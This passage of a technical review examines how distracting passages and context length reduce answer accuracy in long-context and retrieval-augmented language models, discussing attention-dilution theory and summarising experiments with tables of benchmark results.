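Sharpening attention during training has worked better. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 19 million parameters, to remember the last bit written in a sequence of 512 symbols and ignore everything after it. A training penalty on spread-out attention cut the errors about tenfold, but nothing they tried removed them all. Sharpening helps only if the evidence has the top score, and in one run a sharpened head placed nearly all its weight on the wrong position.

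### The strongest distractor

The dilution bound treats distractor scores as fixed, but in practice they vary, and a larger context is more likely to contain an unusually high one. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, build their theory on this. The evidence's score is at most $\gamma$, and the $N$ distractor scores are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. They also assume that a reader whose evidence gets less than some threshold weight $\rho$ does no better than a baseline accuracy $a_0$, such as guessing. At a softmax temperature of 1, accuracy is then at most

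$$a_0 + (1-a_0)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)^{N}, \qquad b = \gamma + \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

A single distractor that scores above $b$ pushes the evidence below the threshold, and the probability that none of the $N$ distractors scores above $b$ is $\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$. With $\rho = 0.5$ and an evidence score three standard deviations above the average distractor, that probability is 87% for 100 distractors, 26% for 1,000 and practically zero for 10,000. Apart from the baseline, this is the argument Reimers and Gurevych made about embedding search, applied to an attention head.

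Accuracy collapses unless $\gamma$ keeps up with the highest of $N$ draws, which grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. With $\sigma = 1$, that is about 3.7 for 1,000 distractors and 4.8 for 100,000, much less than the 6.9 and 11.5 that the dilution bound requires.

The two results are compatible because the theorem of Ghaffari and colleagues counts only the strongest distractor and drops the others from the softmax sum. The margin it gives is therefore necessary but may not be sufficient. A distractor with $\sigma = 1$ adds $e^{1/2}$, or about 1.65, to the sum on average. A thousand of them add about 1,650, while evidence with a score of 3.7 adds about 41 and gets a weight of 2%. To get half the weight, it would need a score of about 7.4, or $\ln N + 1/2$. Ghaffari and colleagues acknowledge that the growing sum is a second, cumulative way for soft attention to fail.

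When distractor scores are widely spread, the evidence mainly has to outscore the strongest distractor. Once the standard deviation of the scores, $\sigma$, exceeds about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, a few top distractors make up most of the distractor sum. With 1,000 distractors and $\sigma = 5$, the evidence needs a score of around 19, far above $\ln N \approx 6.9$.

Attention scores in real heads only roughly fit the bell curve. Ghaffari and colleagues hid a sentence containing a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 filler sentences and recorded how much attention each sentence received. In Gemma-3-4B, statistical tests rejected the bell curve at all three sizes. The average highest score, in standardised units, was 2.3, 4.2 and 3.0, against predictions of 2.4, 2.8 and 3.0. Llama-3-8B's scores were within 7% of the prediction each time. So in short contexts of filler, the square-root law roughly predicts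 the strongest competitor's score, except in Gemma-3-4B with 50 filler sentences.

They also apply the theorem to extraction. If a gate (their word for a selector) passes at most $K$ distractors and misses the evidence with probability $\eta$, they replace $N$ with $K$ in the exponent and add $\eta$ to the bound. But this is an upper bound on accuracy, so adding $\eta$ raises it for gates that miss the evidence more often, and the inequality cannot show that gating helps. A more natural assumption is that a reader without the evidence scores only $a_0$, which multiplies the power of $\Phi$ by $1-\eta$. With a baseline of zero, 1,000 distractors, $K = 10$ and $\eta = 0.3$, gating then raises the bound from 26% to 69%.

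Even that depends on the surviving distractors being an ordinary sample. If the selector ranks text much as the attention head does, it will keep the ten strongest distractors, and the highest competing score won't change. Extraction still shrinks the sum in the softmax denominator. In the example with a score of 3.7, keeping only the top ten of 1,000 distractors raises the evidence's weight from 2% to roughly a fifth.

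### Corrections that grow with length

Several model designs multiply attention scores by a factor that increases with the number of tokens $n$. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen-style scaling, YaRN, SWAN-GPT, scalable-softmax and scale-invariant attention among them. Multiplying by $\ln n$ directly counteracts the dilution. A margin of $D$ becomes $D \ln n$, so each distractor's contribution falls to $n^{-D}$ of the evidence's, and the total from $n$ distractors stays bounded if $D$ is at least 1.

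How much this helps depends on the distractors. Suppose a model has margins of 8 over filler and 2.5 over related distractors at 4,096 tokens, and multiplies its scores by $\ln n / \ln 4096$, which is 1.42 at 131,072 tokens. With the earlier example's 128,000 distractor tokens, the evidence's weight rises from 0.74 to 0.99 if they are all filler, from 0.10 to 0.25 if 10% are related, and from 0.012 to 0.033 if all are related. The correction recovers most of the weight lost to length alone but does little against text that resembles the evidence. The calculation assumes that training does not change the margins.

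Theorists disagree on how fast the critical factor should grow with $n$, which Bruno and colleagues attribute to different assumptions about the competing scores. Models with a fixed gap between relevant and irrelevant tokens give a factor proportional to $\ln n$, and some with bell-curve scores give $\sqrt{\ln n}$. In their own model, the keys are random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the critical factor depends on how many lie close to the query. It grows like $n^{2/(d-1)}$, which is proportional to $n$ in three dimensions. In 128 dimensions, a thousandfold longer context requires a factor only about 12% larger.

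Below the critical rate, the head averages over more and more tokens, and none keeps a noticeable weight. Above it, all the weight goes to the closest key, so too strong a correction turns soft attention into unique hard attention. A handful of keys share the weight only near the critical rate.

### When relevance depends on three tokens

All these results assume that a score can separate evidence from distractors. Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that a few layers cannot always compute such a score. In their example, a text states that Alice is exhausted and Bob is excited, and the question is how Bob feels. "Exhausted" is irrelevant only because it describes Alice and the question is about Bob. Judging this requires three tokens, but an attention score compares two. A layer can merge "Alice" into the vector for "exhausted" so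 that a later layer can compare it with the question, but each vector can hold only limited information. They conclude from an earlier theoretical result that a transformer's depth, width, vector size or numerical precision must grow as a power of the context length to solve such problems in general.

They aim this argument at retrievers and other small filters, and concede that a large model should in theory have enough room, since Llama 3 8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. The argument therefore counts at least as much against a small selector as against a large reader's attention, and it does not support extraction as such.

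They argue separately against fine-tuning the reader. Standard fine-tuning adds a learned adjustment to each score. To suppress noise without disturbing how the head divides its attention among relevant tokens, the adjustment must be large and negative for every noise token and nearly equal for all the relevant ones. They prove that the adjustments for relevant tokens can differ by only about 0.1 if the weights on those tokens are to stay within 10% of their ideal values, and they replace the linear adjustment with a curved one that is easier to keep nearly equal across relevant tokens. The obstacle looks modest in their results. When Llama-3.1-8B was given the evidence and three distracting documents, its average accuracy on five datasets was 50.2% before fine-tuning, 72.0% after standard fine-tuning and 74.2% with the curved adjustment.

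Attention scores also depend on where the question appears in the input. Tokens gather information only from earlier tokens, so the passages' keys can reflect the question only if it comes before them. With the same model and documents, moving the question from last to first raised accuracy before fine-tuning from 46.7% to 52.4% on Natural Questions and from 45.6% to 52.1% on TriviaQA. GPT-4o gained about 5 points on Natural Questions and 2 on TriviaQA, while Qwen2.5-7B gained nothing on Natural Questions and 3 points on TriviaQA.

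### Writing more tokens with the same weights

A reader can also generate a chain of reasoning before it answers, which gives it more chances to attend to the evidence. Bansal and colleagues prove a limit on what each generated token can pick up. Let $a_t$ be the attention that generated token $t$ gives the evidence, $v_*$ the evidence's value vector and $o_t$ the head's output at that token. For any direction $u$, such as one that favours the correct answer,

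$$\langle u, o_t \rangle \le a_t \langle u, v_* \rangle + (1 - a_t) \max_{j \ne *} \langle u, v_j \rangle$$

where the angle brackets are dot products. If a generated token gives the evidence 1% of its attention, its output can carry at most 1% of the evidence's signal, and other tokens supply the rest. Generating a thousand such tokens does not fix this, because every later token reads from the same diluted sources.

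The inequality holds for any weighted average, but it is informative only if $a_t$ stays small. Bansal and colleagues make an exception for a generated token that attends strongly to the evidence, since later tokens can then read from it. This exception may cover a lot of ordinary reasoning, because each generated token has its own query even though the model's parameters are fixed. Once a model has written "London" in answer to the first half of the river question, its next queries may match the Thames sentence much better than the original question did.

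Bansal and colleagues' remedy is to change the model's weights. They process the context once, store its keys and values, and then take a few training steps that adjust only the matrices that produce queries. They prove that a step that increases the evidence's attention moves the query towards the evidence's key and away from the average key, and that the gain is largest when attention is most spread out. The proof assumes a training signal that identifies the evidence, but the method has no such signal and instead trains the model to predict the next token in random stretches of the context. It still improved Qwen3-4B by an average of 12.6 points on parts of the long-document benchmark LongBench-v2. Gains were smaller on summarisation tasks, where finding a particular passage matters less.

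### Why low weight need not mean a wrong answer

The formulas describe how one head in one layer divides its attention, but the layer's output also depends on the value vectors, so a small share of attention can be enough. Liu, Ash and colleagues point out that the head's learned value matrix can map irrelevant tokens to zero. If the evidence has a weight of 0.01 and every other token's value vector is zero, the output is 0.01 times the evidence's value vector, and the normalisation step between layers can then restore its size. Dilution does no harm in that case, as long as the number of tokens with competing values stays limited.

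This works less well in most current models, which add a layer's output to the token's existing vector before they normalise, so a small output stays small relative to that vector. It also can't remove a distractor whose value vector looks like an answer. A head could learn to zero out "The grass is green", but a passage that names the wrong river contains the same kind of content as the evidence.

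Attention weights can also understate a token's influence. Liu, Ash and colleagues found small models that gave an incorrect token more attention than the correct one and still answered correctly. When they multiplied each weight by the size of the token's value vector, the correct token scored highest.

Accuracy also falls much less than the weights do. In the table's calculation, the evidence's weight drops about sixtyfold as related distractors replace filler. When Gao and colleagues tested the same replacement on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 62%.

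## Experiments that add distractors while the evidence stays present

A model can lose most of its attention on the evidence and still answer correctly, so accuracy has to be measured directly. Several groups have done this by adding distractors while keeping the evidence in the input, which fixes $P(R)$ at 1. Accuracy should fall like $T/N$ under the capacity model, or drop steeply and then level off under the softmax formula. It should not decline at all if the reader ignores distractors.

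### Raising the share of related passages

Gao and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests. They took questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA and placed the passage with the answer among enough distractors to reach a set length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. At each length, they raised the share of related passages in steps from 0 to 100%. They found the related passages with a keyword search of Wikipedia and used GPT-4o-mini to remove any that contained the answer. The rest of the distractors were repeated filler sentences or random Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to 200 questions per setting. A manual check of 400 grades found 17 correct answers marked wrong.

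The table gives accuracy (%) on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with repeated sentences as the filler.

| Share of related passages | Approximate number | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 87.0 | 68.0 | 91.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 88.0 |
| 5% | 50 | 76.0 | 42.5 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 100 | 72.5 | 45.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% | 400 | 66.0 | 41.0 | 82.0 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 62.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

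The first 10% of related passages caused 58% of Llama's total loss, 63% of Qwen2.5-7B's and half of Qwen3-Next-80B's. If accuracy had fallen linearly, they would have caused only 10%. (The paper's text attributes the 58% to Qwen2.5-7B, but its accuracy tables show it is Llama's.) Some early drops were even sharper, such as on TriviaQA, where about ten related passages in a thousand cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81% to 63%.

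With 200 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. That is small relative to most of the losses at 128,000 tokens but large relative to the losses in short contexts. At 4,000 tokens, where 10% means about three passages, Llama lost nothing at 10% and 6.5 points at 100%, a loss too small to show the shape of the curve. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 91% on PopQA with 128,000 tokens of random passages also looks like a mistake, because it scored 74.5% with 64,000 tokens.

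The type of filler also matters. With 128,000 tokens of filler and no related passages, Llama-3.2-1B answered 55.5% of Natural Questions correctly when the filler was repeated sentences, but only 30.5% when it was random Wikipedia passages. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several pieces of evidence, even Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 90% with repeated sentences to 69% with random passages. Its accuracy was about the same, 69.5%, when related passages replaced all the random ones.

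### Taking passages out again

Gao and colleagues also tested removing passages, as a filter would. One filter started from 131,000 tokens, 80% in related passages and 20% in random ones, and removed related passages in steps of about 20,000 tokens until 27,000 remained. A second filter started from the opposite mixture and removed random passages. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B improved equally under both filters down to 47,000 tokens. Removing related passages worked better only in the last step, when their share fell from 44% to 3%. In another test, the researchers shrank the context while holding the related share at 20%, 50% or 80%, and the three accuracy curves largely overlapped. They conclude that filters help mainly by shortening the context, and that removing related passages adds a clear benefit only when hardly any are left.

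That conclusion may not hold for stronger readers. The main sweep includes mixtures close to the start and end points of both filters, so it allows a rough estimate of each filter's gain.

| Reader and question set | Gain from removing related passages | Gain from removing random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 18 points | 10 points |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Natural Questions | 10 points | 2 points |
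| Qwen3-Next-80B, HotpotQA | 15 points | 10.5 points |

On Natural Questions, removing random passages helps the larger model little, presumably because they hardly distracted it. Removing related passages instead adds about 8 points to either model's gain. That difference makes up most of the larger model's gain from removing related passages, but less than half of Llama's.

The gain from removing random passages also doesn't fit the softmax calculation, in which removing filler barely changes the evidence's weight. Gao and colleagues measured their margins against repeated sentences. Random Wikipedia passages may score closer to the evidence, or longer input may hurt small readers in some way the formula leaves out.

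They advise keeping related passages out of the context from the start, because removing 90% of them may recover only a fraction of the loss. This is too pessimistic for hard extraction, because a selector can cut the context below 27,000 tokens. In a 4,000-token context made up entirely of about thirty related passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.5% on Natural Questions, recovering 20.5 of the 25 points it lost at 128,000 tokens. Qwen3-Next-80B recovered 10.5 of its 14. So a selector that cut a thousand passages to thirty and kept the evidence could recover most of the lost accuracy even if every other passage it kept were a distractor. A real selector would do somewhat worse, because the distractors it kept would be the most convincing ones.

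### Weaker competitors at the same length

Filtering out distractors also shortens the context. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* by replacing distractors instead of removing them. Each context contained twenty 50-word snippets from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia text, and one snippet contained the answer. In the strong version, the other nineteen were the top keyword-search results that lacked the answer. The control kept four of those and replaced the other fifteen with snippets from far down the ranking. Both versions were about 1,500 tokens long.

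| Reader | Evidence only | 19 strong competitors | 4 strong, 15 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, exact match | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Phi-2, word-overlap F1 | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, word-overlap F1 | 0.683 | 0.387 | 0.455 |

Replacing some competitors with weaker ones helped both models, although Qwen's 4.5-point gain in exact match could be chance. The swap recovered less than a quarter of the loss caused by adding the nineteen competitors. The rest of the loss may come from having twenty snippets to read, whatever they contain, or from the four strong competitors that stayed, since Gao and colleagues found that the first few related passages do the most harm. A control with nineteen weak competitors would separate the two explanations.

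The result also depends on snippet length. With 80-word snippets, nineteen strong competitors lowered Qwen's exact match by only 1.5 points, compared with 29.5 points at 50 words, and replacing them with weak ones recovered none of the loss. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer snippets keep more of the text supporting the answer, which makes the right one easier to recognise. When they increased the number of competitors to 79, still with 80-word snippets, exact match fell from 31.0 to 24.0 and F1 from 0.575 to 0.411, so Qwen kept more than 70% of its original score on both measures. The decline was nearly the same with embedding search instead of keyword search.

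*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the token count and the position of the evidence about the same. It used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, each with twenty Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which contain the evidence. The researchers removed distracting paragraphs and lengthened the remaining ones with text from the same articles. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 scored up to 10% higher with fewer documents, and the effect was stronger in the larger versions (70 and 27 billion parameters) than in the small ones. Qwen2 scored about the same regardless of the number of documents. Some models evidently do worse with more documents even when the total amount of text doesn't change.

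### Decoys that match the evidence

Ghaffari and colleagues used decoys that differ from the evidence as little as possible, whereas retrieved passages differ from it in many ways at once. They hid a fact among 100, 300, 500 or 1,000 sentences from a public-domain novel, added decoy sentences that gave other values in the same phrasing, and asked GPT-4o for the fact. The longest prompts had about 85,000 characters, or roughly 20,000 tokens. GPT-4o answered all ten trials correctly with 100 sentences and eight out of ten at each of the other lengths, and every wrong answer was a decoy's value.

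This is weak evidence of a decline, because a reader that was right 85% of the time at every length would score ten out of ten at the shortest length about a fifth of the time. The sentence count also includes the novel's own sentences, so the test does not show how accuracy depends on the number of decoys. Ghaffari and colleagues fitted their theorem's curve to the four points and got a baseline accuracy of 78%, higher than guessing among several values would give. If the plateau is real, the theorem does not explain it.

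In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026) repeatedly drew question sets of different sizes to see when results stabilize, and found that small sets can hide or exaggerate the effects of passage order. They also re-examined an industry study and traced discrepancies to its narrow range of questions and its use of language models as judges. They studied passage order rather than the number of distractors, but ten trials per point would be very few for measuring the effect of either.

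Ghaffari and colleagues ran a more revealing test on Gemma-3-4B. They used fifty distractors throughout and varied how many were decoys, which were copies of the evidence sentence with only the number changed. Each point has 15 trials. The last column is the accuracy of picking one of the matching sentences at random, which is $1/(k+1)$ with $k$ decoys.

| Decoys among the 50 distractors | Gemma-3-4B accuracy | Random choice |
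|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

The results are close to random choice throughout, though Ghaffari and colleagues read them as a steep drop followed by a low plateau, caused by confusable text. Neither a reader nor a selector could do better than guess, because when several sentences give different values for the same code in the same words, nothing in the text shows which one is right. When the distractors were codes with a different label, such as "backup code", Gemma's accuracy stayed at 100% with 20, 50 or 100 of them. The conflicting statements in Liu's test have the same flaw, since they give the river a second code in the same wording as the first.

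*Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2026) removes this ambiguity by generating simplified English from logical formulas, so that the distractors look like evidence but provably do not interfere with it. Models had to find the sentences that produce a contradiction, and they already struggled with 128 sentences, or about 1,600 tokens. But the task requires logical inference, so a small selector that scores one sentence at a time would probably struggle even more.

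### When random passages seemed to help

For a while, the best-known result about irrelevant text came from *The Power of Noise* (2024), which reported that adding random documents to the input improved answers. *R^3AG* (2024), a workshop proposal, summarised this as an accuracy gain of more than 30%. If the result held generally, deleting irrelevant passages could make answers worse, even with a selector that identified them perfectly.

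The 2024 paper found that distracting passages did harm and random ones did not, but later work supported only half of this finding. Amiraz and colleagues replaced the two classes with their continuous measure of how misleading a passage is, then paired the evidence passage with one passage from either end of the scale. On Natural Questions, a weakly distracting passage lowered the scores of all seven models, by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and a strongly distracting one lowered them by 6 to 11. Llama-3.3-70B lost 1 point with the weak passage and 6 with the strong one.

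Gao and colleagues also found no large gain from random passages. As they increased the random Wikipedia text around the evidence from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions rose from 88.5% to a peak of 90%, then fell to 82.5%, while Qwen3-Next-80B's stayed between 89.5% and 94%. Levy and colleagues found that the larger versions of their models improved as they added random documents. However, their shorter document sets may have contained more text from the evidence's own articles, in which case the random documents would have replaced text that was more distracting. Random text seems roughly harmless when the reader is strong and the question needs only one passage, and there is little reason to add it.

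### Results on stronger models

Most of these readers are small, but a few tests used large commercial models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added a single distractor to problems from eleven datasets. The distractor was a random document, an unrelated chat history or a misleading text that a language model wrote for that problem. The table shows the scores on the three datasets that involve retrieved text.

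| Model and distractor | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 65.6 | 84.0 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, random document | 65.1 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, misleading text | 64.0 | 33.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, none | 60.4 | 77.0 | 85.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, random document | 53.4 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, misleading text | 37.6 | 72.4 | 64.3 |

One misleading text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores by about 50 points on two datasets and barely changed them on the third, where gpt-oss-120b had its largest drop. Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, needs more caution because it comes from an 8-billion-parameter model and compares harmonic means, which a single very low score can dominate. One of that model's tool-use scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8, while the plain average of its eleven scores fell by 45%.

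Ghaffari and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 on 300 short records totaling about 20,000 tokens, asking questions such as which castle belongs to a fictional character. Both models answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated notes. When every record used the same template for a different character, Claude got 32 of 36 right and GPT-4.1 got 58 of 60. Over a third of the Claude calls had failed with timeouts or rate limits, so the sample may be missing some of the hardest cases. Records about relatives with the same surname caused fewer errors, none from Claude and one from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 cited the correct record every time, even when it gave the wrong castle.

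Gemini 2.5 models make the same kind of error in *VELD-QA*, the October 2026 comparison in which GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models came within about 4 points of their evidence-only scores. The larger Gemini losses seem to come from the extra pages, because the gap disappears on single-page chart questions, where the retrieval and evidence-only settings supply the same page. The newest of these models therefore tolerate one or two extra pages well. It is much less clear how they would handle a thousand related passages, because the strongest reader in the sweep by Gao and colleagues is an open model from 2025.

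### The shape of the decline

The best data on the shape of the accuracy curve come from the contexts in which Gao and colleagues used only related passages. These contexts are also the most realistic for a long list of search results, since a search engine picks passages that resemble the question. The table gives accuracy (%) on Natural Questions. The last row shows what Llama-3.1-8B would score if its capacity were thirty passages and its accuracy fell in proportion to $T/N$ beyond that.

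| Reader | 4K tokens (30 passages) | 8K (60) | 16K (130) | 32K (260) | 64K (510) | 128K (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.5 | 31.0 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 24.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.5 | 83.0 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 88.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B under $T/N$ | 82.5 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

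The larger readers decline far more slowly than $T/N$ predicts, and a bigger $T$ does not fix the mismatch. Llama-3.1-8B loses about 4 points each time the number of passages doubles, and Qwen3-Next-80B loses about 2, whereas a capacity of 500 passages would predict no loss up to 64,000 tokens and then a halving. Llama-3.2-1B loses nearly half its score at the first doubling, but then levels off at around 24%, which may be roughly what it can answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B drops 22 points at the last doubling, but it drops about as far with random passages alone, so that fall has more to do with length than with competition.

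The early drop and plateau is a better description, but "plateau" is too strong. At 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of the context already contains about a hundred related passages, more than many systems retrieve. Between 50 and 1,000 related passages, Llama-3.1-8B loses another 14 points, or about 3 per doubling, which is close to its rate of loss in the table above. The curve looks flat on the right because each further 10% of the context is a smaller proportional increase in the number of related passages. A slow decline with the logarithm of that number fits both sets of results.

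The number of related passages also affects scores more than the repeated sentences around them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.5% with about thirty related passages alone and 78% with about thirty placed among 124,000 tokens of repeated sentences. A strong reader model shows almost no decline with neutral filler. Qwen3-Next-80B's score fell only from 93% to 91.5% as the repeated sentences grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

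Because accuracy declines this slowly, extraction has less room to improve on full-context reading than the capacity model predicted. Break-even recall can be estimated here, as it was from Li and Ouyang's scores, by using each reader's accuracy in 4,000 tokens of repeated sentences as its evidence-only score. If the reader can't answer any of the questions without the passages, a selector must find the evidence for 95% of questions with Qwen3-Next-80B, and 93% with Llama-3.1-8B, to match full-context reading of thirty related passages. At a thousand passages, the thresholds are 83% and 70% for these two readers and 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. The thresholds are lower if the reader already knows some of the answers, and they rise with every distractor the selector lets through.

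## Experiments that separate length from competition

Adding distractors usually lengthens the input, so both the extra length and the distractors' content could do harm. If extra tokens hurt a reader whatever they contain, a selector only has to shorten the input without losing the evidence. If the harm comes from text that competes with the evidence, deleting filler helps little, and the selector has to remove the passages hardest to tell from evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that length does harm by itself. Liu argues that competition causes nearly all the harm in retrieval.

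### Readers that can recite the evidence and still answer wrongly

Du and colleagues split short problems in two and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the parts. The evidence came first, where models find it most easily, and the question came last. In one task, the model read the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. The other tasks came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (programming). The filler was essays by Paul Graham, unrelated to the problems.

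In a separate run, the reader had to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B copied 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it, but its accuracy on MMLU fell from 63% without filler to 39% with it.

Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting. They replaced the essays with whitespace, and in another test moved the whitespace in front of the evidence so that the evidence and question were adjacent. Finally, they masked the filler so that no other token could attend to it, but left the position numbers unchanged. The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each.

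| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Whitespace between evidence and question | Whitespace before both | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 96–97% | 85 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | 12 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| MMLU | 63% | 24 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| HumanEval | 57% | 48 | 32 | 18 | 50 |

The MMLU row is the best evidence for a pure length effect, because the loss is 19 to 24 points whatever the filler. The other three tasks are harder to explain by length alone, because masking hurt performance more than visible whitespace did, even though masking removes every distraction.

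The recitation test is also weaker than it looks, because a model that copies a text generates many tokens, and each copied word helps it locate the next. The MMLU prompt asked only for the number of the correct option, so the model had to use the evidence in essentially one step. Exact recitation shows that the model can access the evidence, but it may still attend little to that evidence when it produces the answer.

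Wrong answers can also come from a bias in the final choice. In *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, Sainath tested three open models on logic problems and traced many apparent reasoning failures to a skewed yes-or-no decision. Simple corrections raised accuracy to between 83% and 93% on several inference rules. Du and colleagues did not check for this bias on MMLU.

Larger commercial models mostly lost less accuracy in the whitespace test. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost nothing on variable sums, 1 point on MMLU, 3 on HumanEval and 7 on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. Claude's reported MMLU score fell from 82% to 15%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so refusals or misformatted answers are a likelier cause than lost ability. Claude's results for variable sums and HumanEval are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error in one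 of them.

### What recitation gains

Du and colleagues have the model copy out the relevant text, then answer from a new prompt that contains only the copy and the question. This is hard extraction in which the model selects its own evidence, whereas other quote-first methods leave the long text in the prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, the method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also added 5.6 points with no filler, so shortening the input may not explain the whole gain.

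They also tried it with GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark whose inputs contain many possibly relevant documents.

| Task and method | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA1, full context | 90.4 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| QA1, recitation first | 92.2 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 88.2 |
| QA2, full context | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 63.2 |
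| QA2, recitation first | 73.2 | 74.0 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 70.6 | 65.4 |

Recitation raised GPT-4o's scores by at most 4 points, on QA2 at 32,000 tokens, but did not stop them from falling with length. On QA2, full-context reading lost 8.0 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, and recitation lost 7.8. This would be expected if the copying step, which still has to read the whole input, also gets worse with length. Du and colleagues left out the open models because those models' failures to copy the right documents pushed their scores below full-context reading.

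None of this settles whether length or competition does the harm, since a fresh prompt removes both.

### The same length with different contents

Liu keeps the length and the position of the evidence fixed and changes only the surrounding text. The model must complete the sentence that gives the river's secret code. The neutral filler consists of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing filler consists of sentences in the same format as the evidence, each giving a code for a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. Liu measures loss as the natural logarithm of the correct code's probability with the evidence alone divided by its probability with the filler added, so a loss of 0.69 means the probability has halved.

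The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens.

| Text around the evidence | Median loss | Correct code less probable by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, visible | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| Random numbers, masked | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Sentences in the evidence's format | 4.76 | 117 |

With visible neutral filler, accuracy on this model stayed between 96% and 100% from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 11% to 21% with competing sentences. Three other models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, also lost almost no accuracy with neutral filler, though Liu tested them with it only up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, whose accuracy fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

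Most of the loss came from conflicting distractors. About one distractor sentence in 51 gives the river a different code, so there are about three conflicting sentences at 2,048 tokens and fifty at 32,000. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97% to 100% when there were no conflicting sentences and 25% to 52% when there was at least one.

Much of this loss is unavoidable, because when the rivals are worded identically, a reader can do no better on average than split its probability evenly among the correct answer and the rivals. With $k$ rivals, the minimum average loss is therefore $\ln(k+1)$. The table compares this minimum, which Liu does not calculate, with Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss at 2,048 tokens.

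| Rival codes for the river | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 |
| Lowest average loss possible | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 |

Even an ideal reader would incur about half the loss at this length. With fifty rivals, the unavoidable loss is about 3.9, and the measured median is 4.76. Liu's main contrast is therefore largely evidence about contradictory sources and less about distraction.

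Sentences about other nouns, which are closer to what a search returns, did little harm. When Liu inserted up to five of them, their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss. But every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival, so the study does not show what hundreds of such sentences do without a rival. In the 300-record test by Ghaffari and colleagues, records in the same template as the evidence did cause errors in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, even though the test had no rival values.

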